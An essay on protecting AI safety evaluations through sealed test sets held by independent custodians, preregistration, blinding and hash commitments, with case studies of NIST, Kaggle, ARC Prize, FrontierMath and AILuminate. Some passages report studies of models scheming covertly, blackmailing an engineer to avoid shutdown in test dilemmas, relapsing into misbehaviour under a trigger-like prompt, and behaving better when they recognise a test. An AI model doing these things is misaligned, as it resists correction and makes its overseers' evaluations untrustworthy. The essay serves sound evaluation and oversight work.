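# Independent custody of sealed test sets and preregistration for AI safety evaluations

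## Why is a developer's own held-out test not enough?

AI developers often train a model to behave safely, test whether the training worked and publish the outcome without involving an outsider at any stage. Independent custody, preregistration and blinding are proposed safeguards for this situation. Under independent custody, an outside body keeps the test questions so that the developer never sees them. In preregistration, the testers make a time-stamped record of their hypotheses, metrics and planned analysis before they see any results. Blinding keeps a participant in the test from knowing something that could bias the result, such as which model produced an answer.

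### Training, testing and transfer

A language model is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters. Developers first set the weights by training the model to predict the next word in an enormous body of text. They then adjust the weights further, in part through reinforcement learning, in which the model answers prompts, a grader scores the answers, and training makes the kinds of answer that score highly more likely.

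Nobody can write a training example for every situation a model will meet, so developers rely on the model to apply what it learned to new ones. A safety transfer claim is the claim that safe behaviour taught in some situations also appears in situations the training did not cover.

Developers usually offer evidence from a held-out test, a set of test items that they did not use in training. The test is in-distribution if its items are of the same kind as the training examples, and out-of-distribution if they differ in subject, format or type of failure. A transfer claim needs an out-of-distribution test. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) gives three conditions for reasoning from a test to behaviour in real use. The sample must be large enough, the inputs must represent real use, and good performance must extend beyond the particular items in the test. A developer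 can keep every item out of training and still fail to meet the last two conditions.

The term "held-out" also does not specify who keeps the test items. A sealed test set is a held-out test whose items the developer of the tested model has not seen and cannot see. Its custodian is the body that keeps it, controls its use and reports the scores.

### A transfer claim from OpenAI

In June 2026 Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI published *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*. They used a language model to write realistic conversations around fifteen "beneficial traits", including truthfulness, openness to correction and caution about possible harm. The conversations covered twelve domains, such as health, law and engineering, and each came with criteria for a good answer. The team trained one model on a mixture containing 5% of this material and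 a comparison model on standard data alone, using the same amount of computing for each. On held-out conversations of the same kind, the first model scored 0.607 and the comparison model scored 0.406.

That result is in-distribution. To test the transfer claim, the team ran both models on 53 other tests of deception, cheating on coding tasks, health advice and related matters. Outside researchers wrote some of these tests and OpenAI wrote others. The trained model did better on 44 of them, and the average gain across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points. Thirty of the improvements and three of the declines were statistically significant.

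Two of the tests came from *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), an earlier study by Apollo Research and OpenAI. It examined scheming, in which a model covertly pursues aims its developers do not share. On the anti-scheming test, the comparison model misbehaved in 68.0% of cases and the trained model in 39.4%. On the deceptive tool use test, the rates were 91.3% and 67.8%.

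In a harder version, the team restricted the special 5% to health conversations and tested the resulting model on matters unrelated to health. That model beat the comparison model on 17 of 19 tests.

This is respectable evidence, but OpenAI built the training data, chose the tests, ran them and wrote the report. Before building the training data, its staff had also run 33 alignment tests on 13 OpenAI models and studied how the scores correlated, so they already knew many of the tests. None of this is improper, but readers have to trust OpenAI on several things that can go wrong without any fraud. *PREP-Eval*, a protocol for AI evaluations proposed by Carro, Burnell and colleagues, lists much the same problems. It adds that system cards, the documents large developers release with new models, contain very little information about unreported tests or about overlap between test and training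 data.

### Test items reach the training data

Contamination occurs when test items, or close copies of them, enter a model's training data. This can happen by accident, because developers gather more text from the web than anyone can read, and many public tests are posted there with their answers. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis that found strong signs of leaked test data in roughly half of 31 models.

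*Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2026) measured how leaked test items affect a model's score. The researchers trained small language models from scratch on text that included between zero and 3,162 copies of MATH, a test of 5,000 competition problems. With ten copies or fewer, the models scored about as badly as models that had never seen the test. At around a hundred copies, scores jumped to the maximum. The advantage disappeared when the researchers reworded the problems or changed only the numbers, because the models had memorised solutions and learned no mathematics they could apply to other problems.

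The largest of these models had 344 million parameters, far fewer than a commercial system, and without leaked items such models could solve practically none of the problems. The experiment therefore leaves open whether a bigger model would learn something more general from leaked items. It also provides little evidence about how many copies do damage later in training. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) reports a trial in which three copies were enough. A model with seven billion parameters scored 53.27% on average after further training on 10,000 clean examples plus three copies of six whole benchmarks, against 42.47% after further training on 15,000 clean examples.

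OpenAI's design gives some protection against contamination, because both models started from the same point and shared the same kind of standard data. An item that leaked into that common material should have helped both. This protection does not cover the special 5%, which was written by a language model that may well have been trained on the public tests. Jagadeesh and colleagues do not describe any search for near copies.

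### The tests resemble the training data

A developer can avoid contamination completely and still choose tests that are too similar to its training data. Anthropic's tests of its own Claude models demonstrate this. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tried to stop the models from misbehaving in fictional dilemmas, for instance by blackmailing an engineer to avoid a shutdown. They generated new scenarios with a structure similar to the test's and trained a model on about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant resisted the temptation to misbehave. Misbehaviour on the test fell from 22% to 15%. When the assistant in the transcripts also reasoned openly about its values, the rate fell to about 3%.

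Anthropic trained a model on scenarios that closely resembled its test, and misbehaviour on the held-out items fell from 22% to 3%. The improvement did not carry over to a broader automated audit that the team had kept apart. Anthropic also tried a much smaller and less similar dataset, in which a user faces the dilemma and the model only gives advice. Training on it produced the same improvement on the original test and better results on the audit. Anthropic could not have told the two kinds of training apart using only the original test.

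*Conditional misalignment* (2026) gives another example of a test missing misbehaviour. The experimenters trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on insecure code, which tends to make a model misbehave across many kinds of task, and then on 10,000 examples of helpful and harmless conduct. The misbehaviour almost disappeared on the standard test, so a developer who ran only that test would have reported that the problem was fixed. But when the experimenters added a system prompt that resembled the original coding data, substantial misbehaviour returned on two of the eight test questions.

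*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) examines safety training inserted before a model's final training stages, and also reports that the effect carried over inconsistently to behaviour the training had not demonstrated. Most of the work used a single, fairly simple setting, and most conditions had only one training run, so the result is a reason for caution but doesn't establish a general rule.

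OpenAI's 53 tests differ on the surface from its training data in format, subject and grading, but Jagadeesh and colleagues concede that some may depend on the same underlying tendencies as the training traits. Across the models they examined, scores on their own trait test had a rank correlation of 0.84 with scores on DeceptionBench, a public deception test (1 would mean an identical ordering). They reasonably regard such shared tendencies as part of their hypothesis. The health-only experiment is their best response to the concern that the tests and training data overlap.

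Sixteen of the 53 tests used data from real traffic on OpenAI's products. The team used these because a model that recognizes it is being tested (evaluation awareness) might behave better only during tests. The trained model did better on 14 of the 16, but the average gain across the 16 was 3.6 points, which implies an average of about 11.5 points on the other 37. The real-traffic tests may have had less room for improvement, but a developer that published only the other 37 would have reported a gain about three times as large as the one on real traffic.

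### Metrics and exclusions follow the results

Suppose that a safety training method does nothing at all. A statistical test with the customary 5% false-positive rate will nevertheless indicate an effect one time in twenty. With ten independent tests, the chance that all ten correctly indicate nothing is 0.95<sup>10</sup>, or about 0.60. The chance of at least one false "success" is therefore

1 − 0.95<sup>10</sup> ≈ 0.40.

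The ten tests can be ten ways to analyse one set of questions. An analyst can take the average score or the share of severe failures, count refusals as good behaviour or leave them out, keep or drop unfinished runs, or switch to another harness (the software around a model in a test that supplies its prompts, tools and memory). Analyses of the same answers overlap, so the chance of a false success will usually be below 40%, but it can still be far above 5%. Because each choice has a reasonable defence, an analyst who has seen the numbers can find the case for a favourable choice convincing without feeling dishonest.

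How a developer treats refusals can change a test's result. OpenAI's trained model refused 23.9% of the prompts in the alignment tests, and the comparison model refused 13.2%. When the team looked only at prompts that neither model refused, the trained model still did better on 19 of 20 tests, so refusals do not explain the overall result. On the anti-scheming test, however, the gain almost vanished, with scores of 0.549 and 0.551. The fall from 68.0% to 39.4% on the same test comes from a different analysis with a different measure. OpenAI published both results, but a less careful developer could have seen both and reported only the one it preferred.

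The remedy is to choose a primary outcome before the test begins, meaning the one measurement that will decide whether the claim holds. Jagadeesh and colleagues mention no preregistration. They report ten "retained" internal health and mental-health tests for which both models had results at training step 200, but do not say how many tests they left out.

They corrected for the number of tests with the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of false findings among the significant results. The procedure sorts the *p*-values (each the probability of a result at least as extreme if there were no effect) from smallest to largest and compares the *k*-th smallest of *m* with a threshold of *k*/*m* times a chosen error level. The largest *p*-value at or below its threshold, and all those smaller than it, count as significant. Thirty significant improvements out of 53 are far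 more than luck would produce. But the correction covers only the tests included in the calculation, and an outsider cannot tell whether there were more than 53.

### Only the good results appear

The 40% figure also applies to a developer that runs ten separate studies and publishes the one that succeeded. A well-documented case from capability testing is Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors type a question, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The votes produce a ranking. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) studied two million of these contests and 243 models, and found that a few companies could test many versions of a model in private, withdraw scores and publish only the best performer. Before releasing Llama 4, Meta had 27 private variants on the site.

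The distortion depends on how noisy the scores are. If all 27 variants were equally good and their scores differed only through normally distributed noise, the highest score would on average be about two standard deviations above the true value. Real variants differ in quality, so part of the winner's lead would be genuine. Choosing the best of 27 versions is ordinary engineering, but it is a mistake to present the score used to choose the winner as a measurement of it. A fresh test of the chosen version would give a fairer figure.

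Several of the authors disclose that they work at Cohere, a competitor with its own models on the site. That is a reason to read their judgments of the site's policies with care, but it does not affect the statistics of picking a maximum.

An outside organisation ran Chatbot Arena, and the public supplied its questions. It had much of what reformers want from an independent test, but companies could still publish selectively because the operator let them withhold scores. Singh and colleagues therefore ask that every score be published permanently, including those of private variants.

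### Which remedy reaches which fault

Custody addresses contamination only if the questions also stay secret during the test. Truong, Wang and colleagues point out in *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?* that a model reached over the internet must receive the full question each time, so every call gives the model's owner a chance to store it. Developers can promise zero data retention, which means storing neither prompts nor answers. Trask and colleagues argue that even this promise may not prevent an accidental leak. They propose mutual secrecy, in which the evaluator does not see the model's weights and the developer does not see the questions.

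An outside custodian can also choose tests that the developer would not have chosen. But the custodian needs to know what the model was trained on to judge whether those tests fall outside the training distribution. A sealed test that resembles the training data provides little evidence about transfer.

No single remedy covers all four faults. Preregistration mainly guards against choices made after the results are known. If the register is public and somebody checks it, it also reveals tests that a developer planned but never reported. Blinding only stops the people who score answers or decide on exclusions from favouring the new model, by hiding which answers came from it.

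| Fault | Custody | Preregistration | Blinding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test items or close copies reach the training data | Yes, while the items stay sealed | No | No |
| Tests resemble the training data | Partly; the custodian must know what the training covered | Partly; the developer must justify the choice of tests in advance | No |
| Metrics or exclusions follow the results | Partly; the custodian calculates the scores | Yes, if the record is specific and the developer discloses departures from it | Partly; scorers cannot favour a model they cannot identify |
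| Only good results appear | Only if the custodian publishes every score | Partly; missing results become visible | No |

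## Who can hold the test set, and what have earlier custodians learned?

Several organisations already keep test questions away from the developers whose systems they test. The US government's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) does so for face recognition software, the company Kaggle for machine-learning competitions, and ARC Prize, Epoch AI and MLCommons for language models. Only the MLCommons test concerns safety, but all five custodians have had to settle who owns the questions, who can see them, who pays and which results become public.

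### NIST brings the software to the test

Truong and colleagues recount that as early as 2006, NIST tested face recognition software on photographs the vendors had not seen. The test now runs continuously. It uses visa photos, mugshots, webcam pictures, selfies, "photos in the wild" and images of child exploitation, according to Route Fifty's *How NIST helps facial recognition make better matches* (2018). Patrick Grother, a NIST scientist who helps run the test, told the news site that hidden images are the gold standard because they leave fewer opportunities to cheat.

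A developer compiles its algorithm into a software library, encrypts and signs the file, and sends it to NIST. NIST checks that the software gives the same output on its own computers as on the developer's, then runs the full test and publishes a report. Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka's *Face Recognition Vendor Test Ongoing Frequently Asked Questions* (2019) forbids the software to contact a server or use any resource except main memory without NIST's explicit permission, so the photographs stay at NIST. If NIST detects an attempt, it stops all tests for that developer and deletes the developer's test reports.

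NIST also gives the developer some protection. It receives compiled code, promises to guard it as proprietary information, and may use it only for the agreed test and to correct errors in earlier runs. A language-model developer would have to hand over its weights to take part in a similar scheme, and the leading companies guard their weights closely.

NIST supplies no training images and accepts one submission from each developer every four months. Grother and colleagues explain that this limit saves computing time and restricts how quickly developers can tune their software to the test. A developer can learn about a secret test without seeing any of it, by submitting many variants and keeping the ones that score well. Under NIST's limit, Meta would have needed more than eight years to submit the 27 private variants it tried on Chatbot Arena. NIST's programme page *Face Technology Evaluations*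 (2016), last updated in April 2025, gives the same limit.

NIST also prevents developers from choosing which results to publish. Under its *Application and Agreement to Participate in the Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2021), developers cannot take part anonymously, NIST publishes all results under the developer's name, and a developer can withdraw only before NIST receives its software. Two small gaps remain. If the software crashes or runs too slowly, NIST asks for a new version and may never disclose the failure. The main results page also shows only each developer's two latest algorithms, though NIST archives the older reports.

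Vendors accept these terms partly because their customers expect a NIST evaluation. Many public and private contracts require one or treat it as a basic qualification, according to Biometric Update's *What are NIST evaluation tests for facial recognition algorithms*. Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm* reports that developers have submitted more than 350 algorithms to one of the tests.

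### Kaggle keeps a second score hidden

Kaggle runs competitions in which entrants build models to make predictions from data. According to Packt's *Developing Kaggle Notebooks*, the host, often a company, sets the problem, the metric and the terms. Kaggle divides the test set into a public part and a private part. Entrants see their scores on the public part throughout the competition, but the final ranking depends on the private part. Hugging Face's *Understanding the leaderboard* describes the same scheme on another platform, which calculates both scores at once but shows the private one only when the competition ends.

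The value of the second score is easiest to see with numbers. Suppose the public part contains 1,000 items and a model answers 80% of such items correctly. The standard error of its score (the typical size of the error due to chance) is

√(0.8 × 0.2 / 1,000) ≈ 1.3 percentage points.

If an entrant submits 100 equally good models whose errors are independent, the best public score will on average be about 2.5 standard errors too high, or roughly 3 points. The private part contains different items, so chance success on the public items does not inflate the winning model's private score. In a real competition, the models answer the same items and much of the chance error in their scores is shared, so the inflation is smaller.

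This protection disappears if the organiser looks at the private scores of all the entries and picks the best. An organiser announced that rule in *Will there be a hidden private test set*, a forum thread on the competition platform DrivenData. A participant objected that people could improve their chances by submitting more often, and asked for a fixed number of final entries. Kaggle has each entrant choose two. If the errors are independent, the higher of two equally good models' scores is on average only about 0.6 standard errors too high.

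Another weakness of Kaggle's usual format is that entrants receive all the test questions, though they aren't given the answers or told which questions belong to the private part. They can study the questions or try to work out the answers by hand. Packt's *Snooping on the leaderboard* reports that Kaggle has prevented this in some competitions by giving entrants only a few examples and substituting the real test set when they submit their work, which is close to NIST's arrangement.

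### ARC Prize separates its tasks by exposure

The ARC Prize Foundation is a non-profit that François Chollet and Mike Knoop founded in 2024. Its ARC-AGI benchmarks are puzzles meant to test whether an AI system can learn something new. In the first two versions, the answer to each puzzle is a grid. The third version consists of interactive games.

ARC Prize's *Official Testing Policy* describes three sets of tasks. Anyone can download the public set. ARC Prize uses the semi-private set to test commercial models, which usually run on their developers' servers, so it has to send the tasks to those companies. It requires them to retain none of the data but concedes that some tasks may leak over time. Only a small number of trusted parties can use the private set, which decides the ranking in ARC Prize's own competition.

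AI companies help to pay for all this. ARC Prize announced five of them as sponsors of the third version, alongside individual donors. Several rules are supposed to keep the money away from the results:

- Sponsors get no access to the semi-private or private tasks and no say over the design of the benchmark. They cannot have a result withheld, changed or delayed, and ARC Prize publishes the names of all donors.
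- Staff and board members must disclose any personal interest in a company whose models ARC Prize tests, including shares, advisory roles and past or pending jobs. Anyone with such an interest takes no part in decisions about testing that company's models or publishing their results.
- A panel of three academics, Todd Gureckis, Melanie Mitchell and Vishal Misra, reviews the testing method and the policy.
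- ARC Prize publishes a result within 30 days of finishing the test if the model is already public. If the model is unreleased, the deadline is 30 days after its release.

The Independent Academic Panel does not review each test result, so it gives less assurance than its name might suggest. The 30-day deadline would also never start if a developer had an unreleased model tested, disliked the score and abandoned the model. ARC Prize also chooses which models to test and may omit some settings of a model, although it promises to say so and explain why.

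ARC Prize looks for leaks by comparing scores on its public and semi-private tasks. Developers can train on the public tasks, so models should score higher on them, and ARC Prize treats a narrowing gap as a warning. Suppose models usually score 70% on the public set and 60% on the semi-private set, but later models score 75% and 74%. One possible cause is that the semi-private tasks have reached the training data.

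The gap can also narrow without a leak, because two scores that approach 100% have to converge. In the third version, the public tasks are harder, so models should score higher on the semi-private set from the start. A leak of the semi-private tasks would therefore widen the gap rather than narrow it.

ARC Prize also sets fixed limits on the difference between the two scores, but it uses them to decide whether to accept a score from an outside team that has submitted its own system for verification.

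| Version | Which set is easier | Largest accepted difference |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | Public | 10 percentage points |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Closely matched | 3 percentage points |
| ARC-AGI-3 | Semi-private | 15 percentage points |

A team that tuned its system to the public ARC-AGI-2 tasks and scored 40% on them but 30% on the semi-private ones would fail this check. The limits help detect overfitting to the public tasks, but they can't show that the semi-private tasks have stayed secret, because a system trained on both sets could easily pass.

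### OpenAI owned the questions in FrontierMath

FrontierMath is a set of very difficult mathematics problems that Epoch AI, a research organisation, commissioned from mathematicians. Nat Friedman, a technology investor, paid for a pilot. Epoch then approached several possible funders and reached an agreement with OpenAI.

Epoch announced the benchmark in November 2024 without mentioning OpenAI. Its contract required it to get permission before disclosing the company's role, and although Epoch had asked, it did not receive permission until shortly before OpenAI announced its o3 model on 20 December. OpenAI reported that o3 had solved about 25% of the problems, up from a previous best of about 2%. Epoch then acknowledged OpenAI's support in its paper, but did not explain who owned the problems or who could see them. Some of the mathematicians who had written the problems learned only afterwards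 that OpenAI was involved.

After public criticism in January 2025, Epoch AI published the terms of its arrangement with OpenAI. According to *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 problems. It had access to the problems and their solutions, except for a holdout of 50. Epoch could test any company's models and publish the scores, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to show the problems to anyone else.

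The statement settles three disputed points. First, OpenAI was to receive the questions in the 50-problem holdout but not the solutions, so the holdout was not wholly unseen. Second, Epoch wrote that it was still "finalizing" this set a month after o3 was announced, so no finished holdout existed when OpenAI published its score. OpenAI had run the test itself on problems whose solutions it possessed. Third, the contract did not prevent Epoch from telling the mathematicians that an AI company was paying for their work. Epoch admitted that many of them did not know and that it should have told them more systematically.

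None of this shows that OpenAI cheated. One of its researchers denied that the company had used the problems to develop o3, and Epoch AI staff said it had promised verbally not to train on them. But Epoch AI mentions no written ban on training, and outsiders could not check. A developer can also benefit from a test without training on it, for example by running it on many early versions of a model and continuing with the one that scores best.

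Even if the holdout had been ready, it could have given only limited reassurance. A developer without the solutions cannot simply train a model to repeat Epoch's answers, but it can pay mathematicians to solve the problems or write similar ones. Scores on 50 problems are also imprecise. If a model's true success rate is 25%, the standard error is about 6 points, so scores from roughly 13% to 37% would be unsurprising. The holdout could expose massive contamination but would probably miss a five-point inflation.

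OpenAI still has a privileged position. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, the page for the hardest part of the revised benchmark, discloses that OpenAI has exclusive access to some of the problems. Readers can now take this into account when comparing OpenAI's scores with a competitor's, but the access still biases the comparison.

For a custodian, the terms of a grant matter more than who gives it. ARC Prize also takes money from the companies whose models it tests, but it keeps the tasks from them. OpenAI got ownership of the problems in return for its funding, and so controlled who else could inspect them.

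### AILuminate applies hidden prompts to safety

MLCommons is an industry association with board members from universities and from small and large companies. Its AILuminate benchmark tests whether a chatbot gives dangerous, illegal or otherwise undesirable answers in twelve categories, such as violent crime, self-harm, privacy and weapons of mass destruction.

*AILUMINATE* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes two sets of 12,000 prompts, each with 1,000 per category. Developers can obtain the practice set. MLCommons keeps the official set confidential and has a reserve that it can rotate into it. Half of the effort goes into imitating users who ask outright for something harmful, and half into imitating users who know a few tricks, such as claiming to be a safety researcher. Neither kind of user adapts to the model's answers as a determined attacker would.

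Three suppliers wrote most of the prompts, which MLCommons owns. The suppliers' contracts forbid them to license the same prompts to several customers. Suppliers could use a language model to help write the prompts but had to record when they did. Requiring this record is sensible because a writer who drafts a secret question with a commercial chatbot may have given it to one of the companies under test.

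MLCommons also hides part of the scoring. Several language models judge the answers together, and MLCommons does not reveal which models they are or how it trained them. Otherwise a developer could put the same judges inside its product, filter out every answer they would mark as a violation, and get a perfect score even if the product were not perfectly safe.

MLCommons' *Technical Users* page also describes an online practice test that uses the private judges. Developers can run it before requesting an official test but are not allowed to publish the results. The page describes the free demonstration test as a 10% sample of the official test, whereas Ghosh and colleagues say the public 10% comes from the practice set. "Official" is probably a slip, because the page elsewhere lists the official prompts as confidential. If the word were correct, about 1,200 of the hidden prompts would be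 public.

The larger difficulty is that MLCommons drew the practice and official prompts at random from the same pool. Practice scores therefore predict official results very well, and MLCommons advertises the practice test as a "very close approximation". But if a developer has adjusted its model to the practice prompts, the official test only presents more prompts of the same kind. The licence forbids training on the practice prompts but lets developers use the scores to guide their work. A good official grade is therefore decent evidence that a model handles this kind of prompt safely, but not that it would handle other kinds safely.

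MLCommons has left several precautions against leaks unused. In an appendix, Ghosh and colleagues report that it does not search the web for copies of its prompts or plant "canaries", distinctive strings that would reveal whether a model had trained on the test. However, it refuses to run official tests on demand and compares scores on old and new prompts.

The sponsors had some influence over the first results. MLCommons chose to test models from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI because of public interest in them. Any other company that sponsored the benchmark could choose whether to be included, so a sponsor that expected a poor grade could have stayed out. Employees of Google, Meta and other AI companies, who know the subject well, also helped to write the benchmark. Under MLCommons' rules, the results of an official test "can be published", whereas NIST's agreement commits it to publishing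 everything.

| Custodian | Owner of the questions | Who pays | Who can see the hidden questions | What becomes public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST | NIST holds the images | US government; developers bear their own costs | NIST | Every completed result, under the developer's name |
| Kaggle | Usually the competition's host | Usually the host | Host and Kaggle; often entrants too, without the answers | Final ranking on the private part |
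| ARC Prize | ARC Prize | Donors, including AI companies | ARC Prize and a few trusted parties; model providers receive the semi-private tasks during a test | Results for the models it selects, normally within 30 days |
| Epoch AI (FrontierMath) | OpenAI, for the problems it commissioned | OpenAI, after a pilot paid for by Nat Friedman | Epoch; OpenAI for a large share | Scores from Epoch's own tests |
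| MLCommons (AILuminate) | MLCommons | MLCommons and company sponsors | MLCommons and its suppliers; model providers receive the prompts during a test | Grades from official tests |

### Should the design be public if the questions are private?

Truong and colleagues propose a general rule that custodians should keep a test's content private and make its design public. The content is the questions, the answers, the rule for marking a response and the formula that turns marks into a score. The design is a definition of what the test is supposed to measure and the evidence that it does measure it.

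Their model is the SAT, the American college admission exam. The College Board keeps current questions secret but publishes the exam's specifications and studies of how well scores predict university grades. A university can therefore judge whether the SAT is useful without seeing the questions on the next exam.

The argument for secrecy is that if a developer doesn't know a test's questions or how much each part counts, trying to raise its score on that test alone is risky, and improving its model in general becomes more attractive. Truong and colleagues cite an economic model by Ederer, Holden and Meyer in which people spread their effort over several tasks when the weights are hidden. In that model, secrecy can do better than any transparent scheme if the people being assessed dislike risk and know better than the assessor which tasks come easily to them. Truong and colleagues acknowledge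 that other assumptions can favour transparency, particularly where a developer responds to a known test by making real improvements.

Sealing a test set prevents outsiders from checking its questions, an objection Truong and colleagues raise themselves in discussing SEAL, the private leaderboards run by the company Scale AI. Researchers cannot repeat SEAL's tests, study the items a model got wrong or confirm that no model had already seen the questions. Scale AI also sells training data to AI developers, so its hidden tests may resemble what its customers bought, and publishing a description of the test's purpose does not remove that suspicion.

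FrontierMath shows that the objection matters in practice. Epoch had experts write and vet the problems and described the benchmark publicly, yet its June 2026 revision addressed errors in 42% of the problems. Readers could not have found those errors from the public description.

A large public sample can help if the custodian chooses it at random. Suppose that outsiders examine *n* randomly chosen questions and find no faults. If a fraction *f* of the whole set were faulty, the chance of finding none would be about (1 − *f*)<sup>*n*</sup>. Setting this chance to 5% gives the largest faulty fraction still reasonably compatible with a clean sample. That fraction is about 0.25% for AILuminate's 1,200 public prompts, but it would be about 22% for FrontierMath's twelve public problems even if Epoch had picked them at random.

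But developers can also use a representative public sample to learn what to prepare for. This is acceptable in a test of general competence, where preparation may bring real improvement, but it is a serious problem in a test of safety transfer. One solution is to publish the sample only after the test. Another is to let independent experts read the whole set under a non-disclosure agreement and publish their findings about its quality. ARC Prize's panel could take on this role, but its current task is to review the policy and general approach.

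Truong and colleagues go too far in keeping the marking rule and the scoring formula private. Hiding them makes gaming harder, but it also lets a custodian change them after seeing the results, which is one of the faults that an outside test of a safety claim should prevent. The custodian should publish the formula in advance, or a hash of it if the formula itself would give away too much.

### What does a hash prove?

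A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any length into a short string of characters. A common one, SHA-256, always produces 64 characters. The same file always gives the same string, but changing a single comma gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to recover an unknown file from its SHA-256 hash or to construct two different files with the same hash.

A custodian can commit itself to a test set without revealing it by publishing a hash of the file before the test, in a place where it cannot later alter the date. After retiring the set, the custodian releases the file, and anyone can recompute the hash and compare it with the published one.

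The custodian should add a long random number to the file before hashing it. Otherwise an outsider who suspected that the file contained a particular short question could hash that guess and see whether the strings matched. In symbols, the custodian publishes

*c* = H(*r* ‖ *T*),

where H is the hash function, *T* is the test set, *r* is the random number and ‖ means that one follows the other. It keeps *r* secret until it releases *T*.

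The custodian can also reveal one question at a time. To allow this, the custodian hashes each question with its own random number, hashes the results in pairs, and repeats the pairing until a single string remains. This structure is called a Merkle tree. To prove that a question belonged to the original set, the custodian reveals the question, its random number and one neighbouring hash at each level. For a set of 12,000 questions, that takes 14 hashes. MLCommons could use this method to release retired prompts while keeping the rest of the official set secret.

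A matching hash proves that the file existed when the custodian published the string and that nobody has changed it since. If Epoch had published the hash of a complete holdout before December 2024, nobody in the FrontierMath dispute would have needed to ask whether the holdout existed when OpenAI announced o3's score.

The hash would not have shown who had seen the holdout, because copying a file doesn't change its hash. A hash also doesn't show that the questions are good, that the answers are correct or that the custodian used this file to test the model. A dishonest custodian could publish the hashes of ten test sets and later release only the one that suited it. To prevent this, custodians should number their commitments in one public list and account for every entry. While the set stays secret, the public can't check the hash, but an auditor with access to the file can.

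### The steps of sound custody

The custodian should set the terms of custody before anyone writes a question. It should own the questions outright, and no developer whose model may take the test should have a right to see them. Writers sign a non-disclosure agreement that also forbids them to sell similar questions elsewhere or to draft their questions with an outside company's chatbot. In return, the custodian tells them who is paying and who will have access. Epoch has since promised to give its contributors this information before they take part.

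The custodian then divides the material into a small public sample, the official test and a reserve. A random division suits a test of general performance because the parts will be equally difficult. For a claim that safe behavior transfers to new kinds of situation, the official test should instead contain kinds that are missing from both the public sample and the developer's training data. The developer therefore has to describe its training data. The custodian should keep the division rule with the test set so that a later auditor can check that nobody moved the hard questions after the first results.

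Once the test set, answers and marking instructions are final, the custodian publishes their hash. Corrections are sometimes necessary, as they were for FrontierMath, and each one needs a new version with its own hash and a public explanation.

From then on the custodian logs who opened which questions, when and why. For every run, it logs the exact version of the model, the harness and the servers that received the questions. MLCommons' software already keeps a journal of each run. A log cannot record what somebody remembered or photographed, but it narrows the search for the source if questions appear in public. It also shows how much of the set has left the custodian's computers. Questions could leak through the harness too. ARC Prize disables web search during its tests because a model that looks up a puzzle could send it to the open web.

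The number of runs needs a limit even if no question leaks, because the developer learns something from every score. NIST allows only one submission every four months. Kaggle sets a looser daily limit but also keeps a second score hidden. A custodian can also reveal less with each run. An exact count of failures on 12,000 prompts can take 12,001 values, so it carries at most about 13.6 bits of information. A grade on AILuminate's five-step scale carries at most about 2.3 bits. The custodian can give the developer only the grade at first and publish the exact figures when it retires the questions.

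Finally, the custodian publishes every result, including poor scores, incomplete runs and tests of models that were never released. The developer agrees to this before the first run and has no right to withdraw afterwards. Of the five, NIST's agreement comes closest to this. A custodian that tests unreleased models may have to delay publication, since a developer can have fair commercial reasons for keeping a new model secret. The delay should have a fixed maximum, counted from the day of the test, so that the score is published even if the developer cancels the model.

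## Can a closed model be tested without its owner seeing the questions?

Unlike NIST's vendors, language-model companies seldom hand over their software. A closed model's weights stay on its owner's computers, and outsiders usually reach the model through an application programming interface (API), which lets a customer's program send text and receive the model's answer. Anyone who tests the model this way has to send the questions to its owner.

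### Where the questions become readable

Encryption protects a question while it crosses the internet, but the developer's server has to decrypt it before the model can process it. The developer's software can then copy the question into a log, a temporary store or a file for investigating misuse. In a safety test, even a few hundred prompts would show the developer which dangers the evaluator cares about and how the fictional users in its prompts disguise their requests.

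Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Position*, give this exposure as the reason why OpenAI's o3 took only ARC Prize's semi-private test and not the private one. They call the general difficulty a mutual privacy problem. Let *P*<sub>M</sub> be the information that the model's owner wants to keep from the evaluator, and *R*<sub>E</sub> the information that the evaluator needs from the owner. Let *P*<sub>E</sub> and *R*<sub>M</sub> be the same sets with the roles reversed. The two sides have a mutual privacy problem if

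*P*<sub>M</sub> ∩ *R*<sub>E</sub> ≠ ∅ and *P*<sub>E</sub> ∩ *R*<sub>M</sub> ≠ ∅,

which means that each side needs something the other wants to hide. "Information" here includes models, datasets and assurances, such as proof that the model under test is the one the company sells.

Evaluators and developers have five ways to deal with the problem, and each asks somebody to trust somebody else.

| Arrangement | Who can read the questions | Who can read the weights | Trust required |
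|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-retention contract | Evaluator; developer during the test | Developer | The evaluator trusts the developer |
| Trusted third party | Evaluator and third party | Developer and third party | Both trust the third party |
| Copy of the weights | Evaluator | Developer and evaluator | The developer trusts the evaluator |
| Secure enclave | Evaluator | Developer | Both trust the chip's manufacturer not to collude with the cloud company |
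| Computation on encrypted data | Evaluator | Developer | Both trust the mathematics and the software that carries it out |

### A promise to store nothing

A zero-retention contract of the kind ARC Prize requires is the simplest arrangement, because the evaluator can use the ordinary API and the developer keeps its weights. However, the evaluator cannot check whether the developer has deleted every question. If the developer keeps a copy, even by accident, the first sign of a leak may be a later model's suspiciously good score.

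The risk also grows with each company that receives the questions. ARC Prize's *Results*, a public table of scores, includes models from fourteen developers dated between 9 June and 20 November 2026. Suppose, purely for illustration, that testing each developer's models carried an independent 1% chance of a leak. The chance of at least one leak would be

1 − 0.99<sup>14</sup> ≈ 0.13.

Nobody knows the true rate, but a custodian that tests the whole industry needs every one of its contracts to hold.

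### ARC Prize and Claude Fable 5

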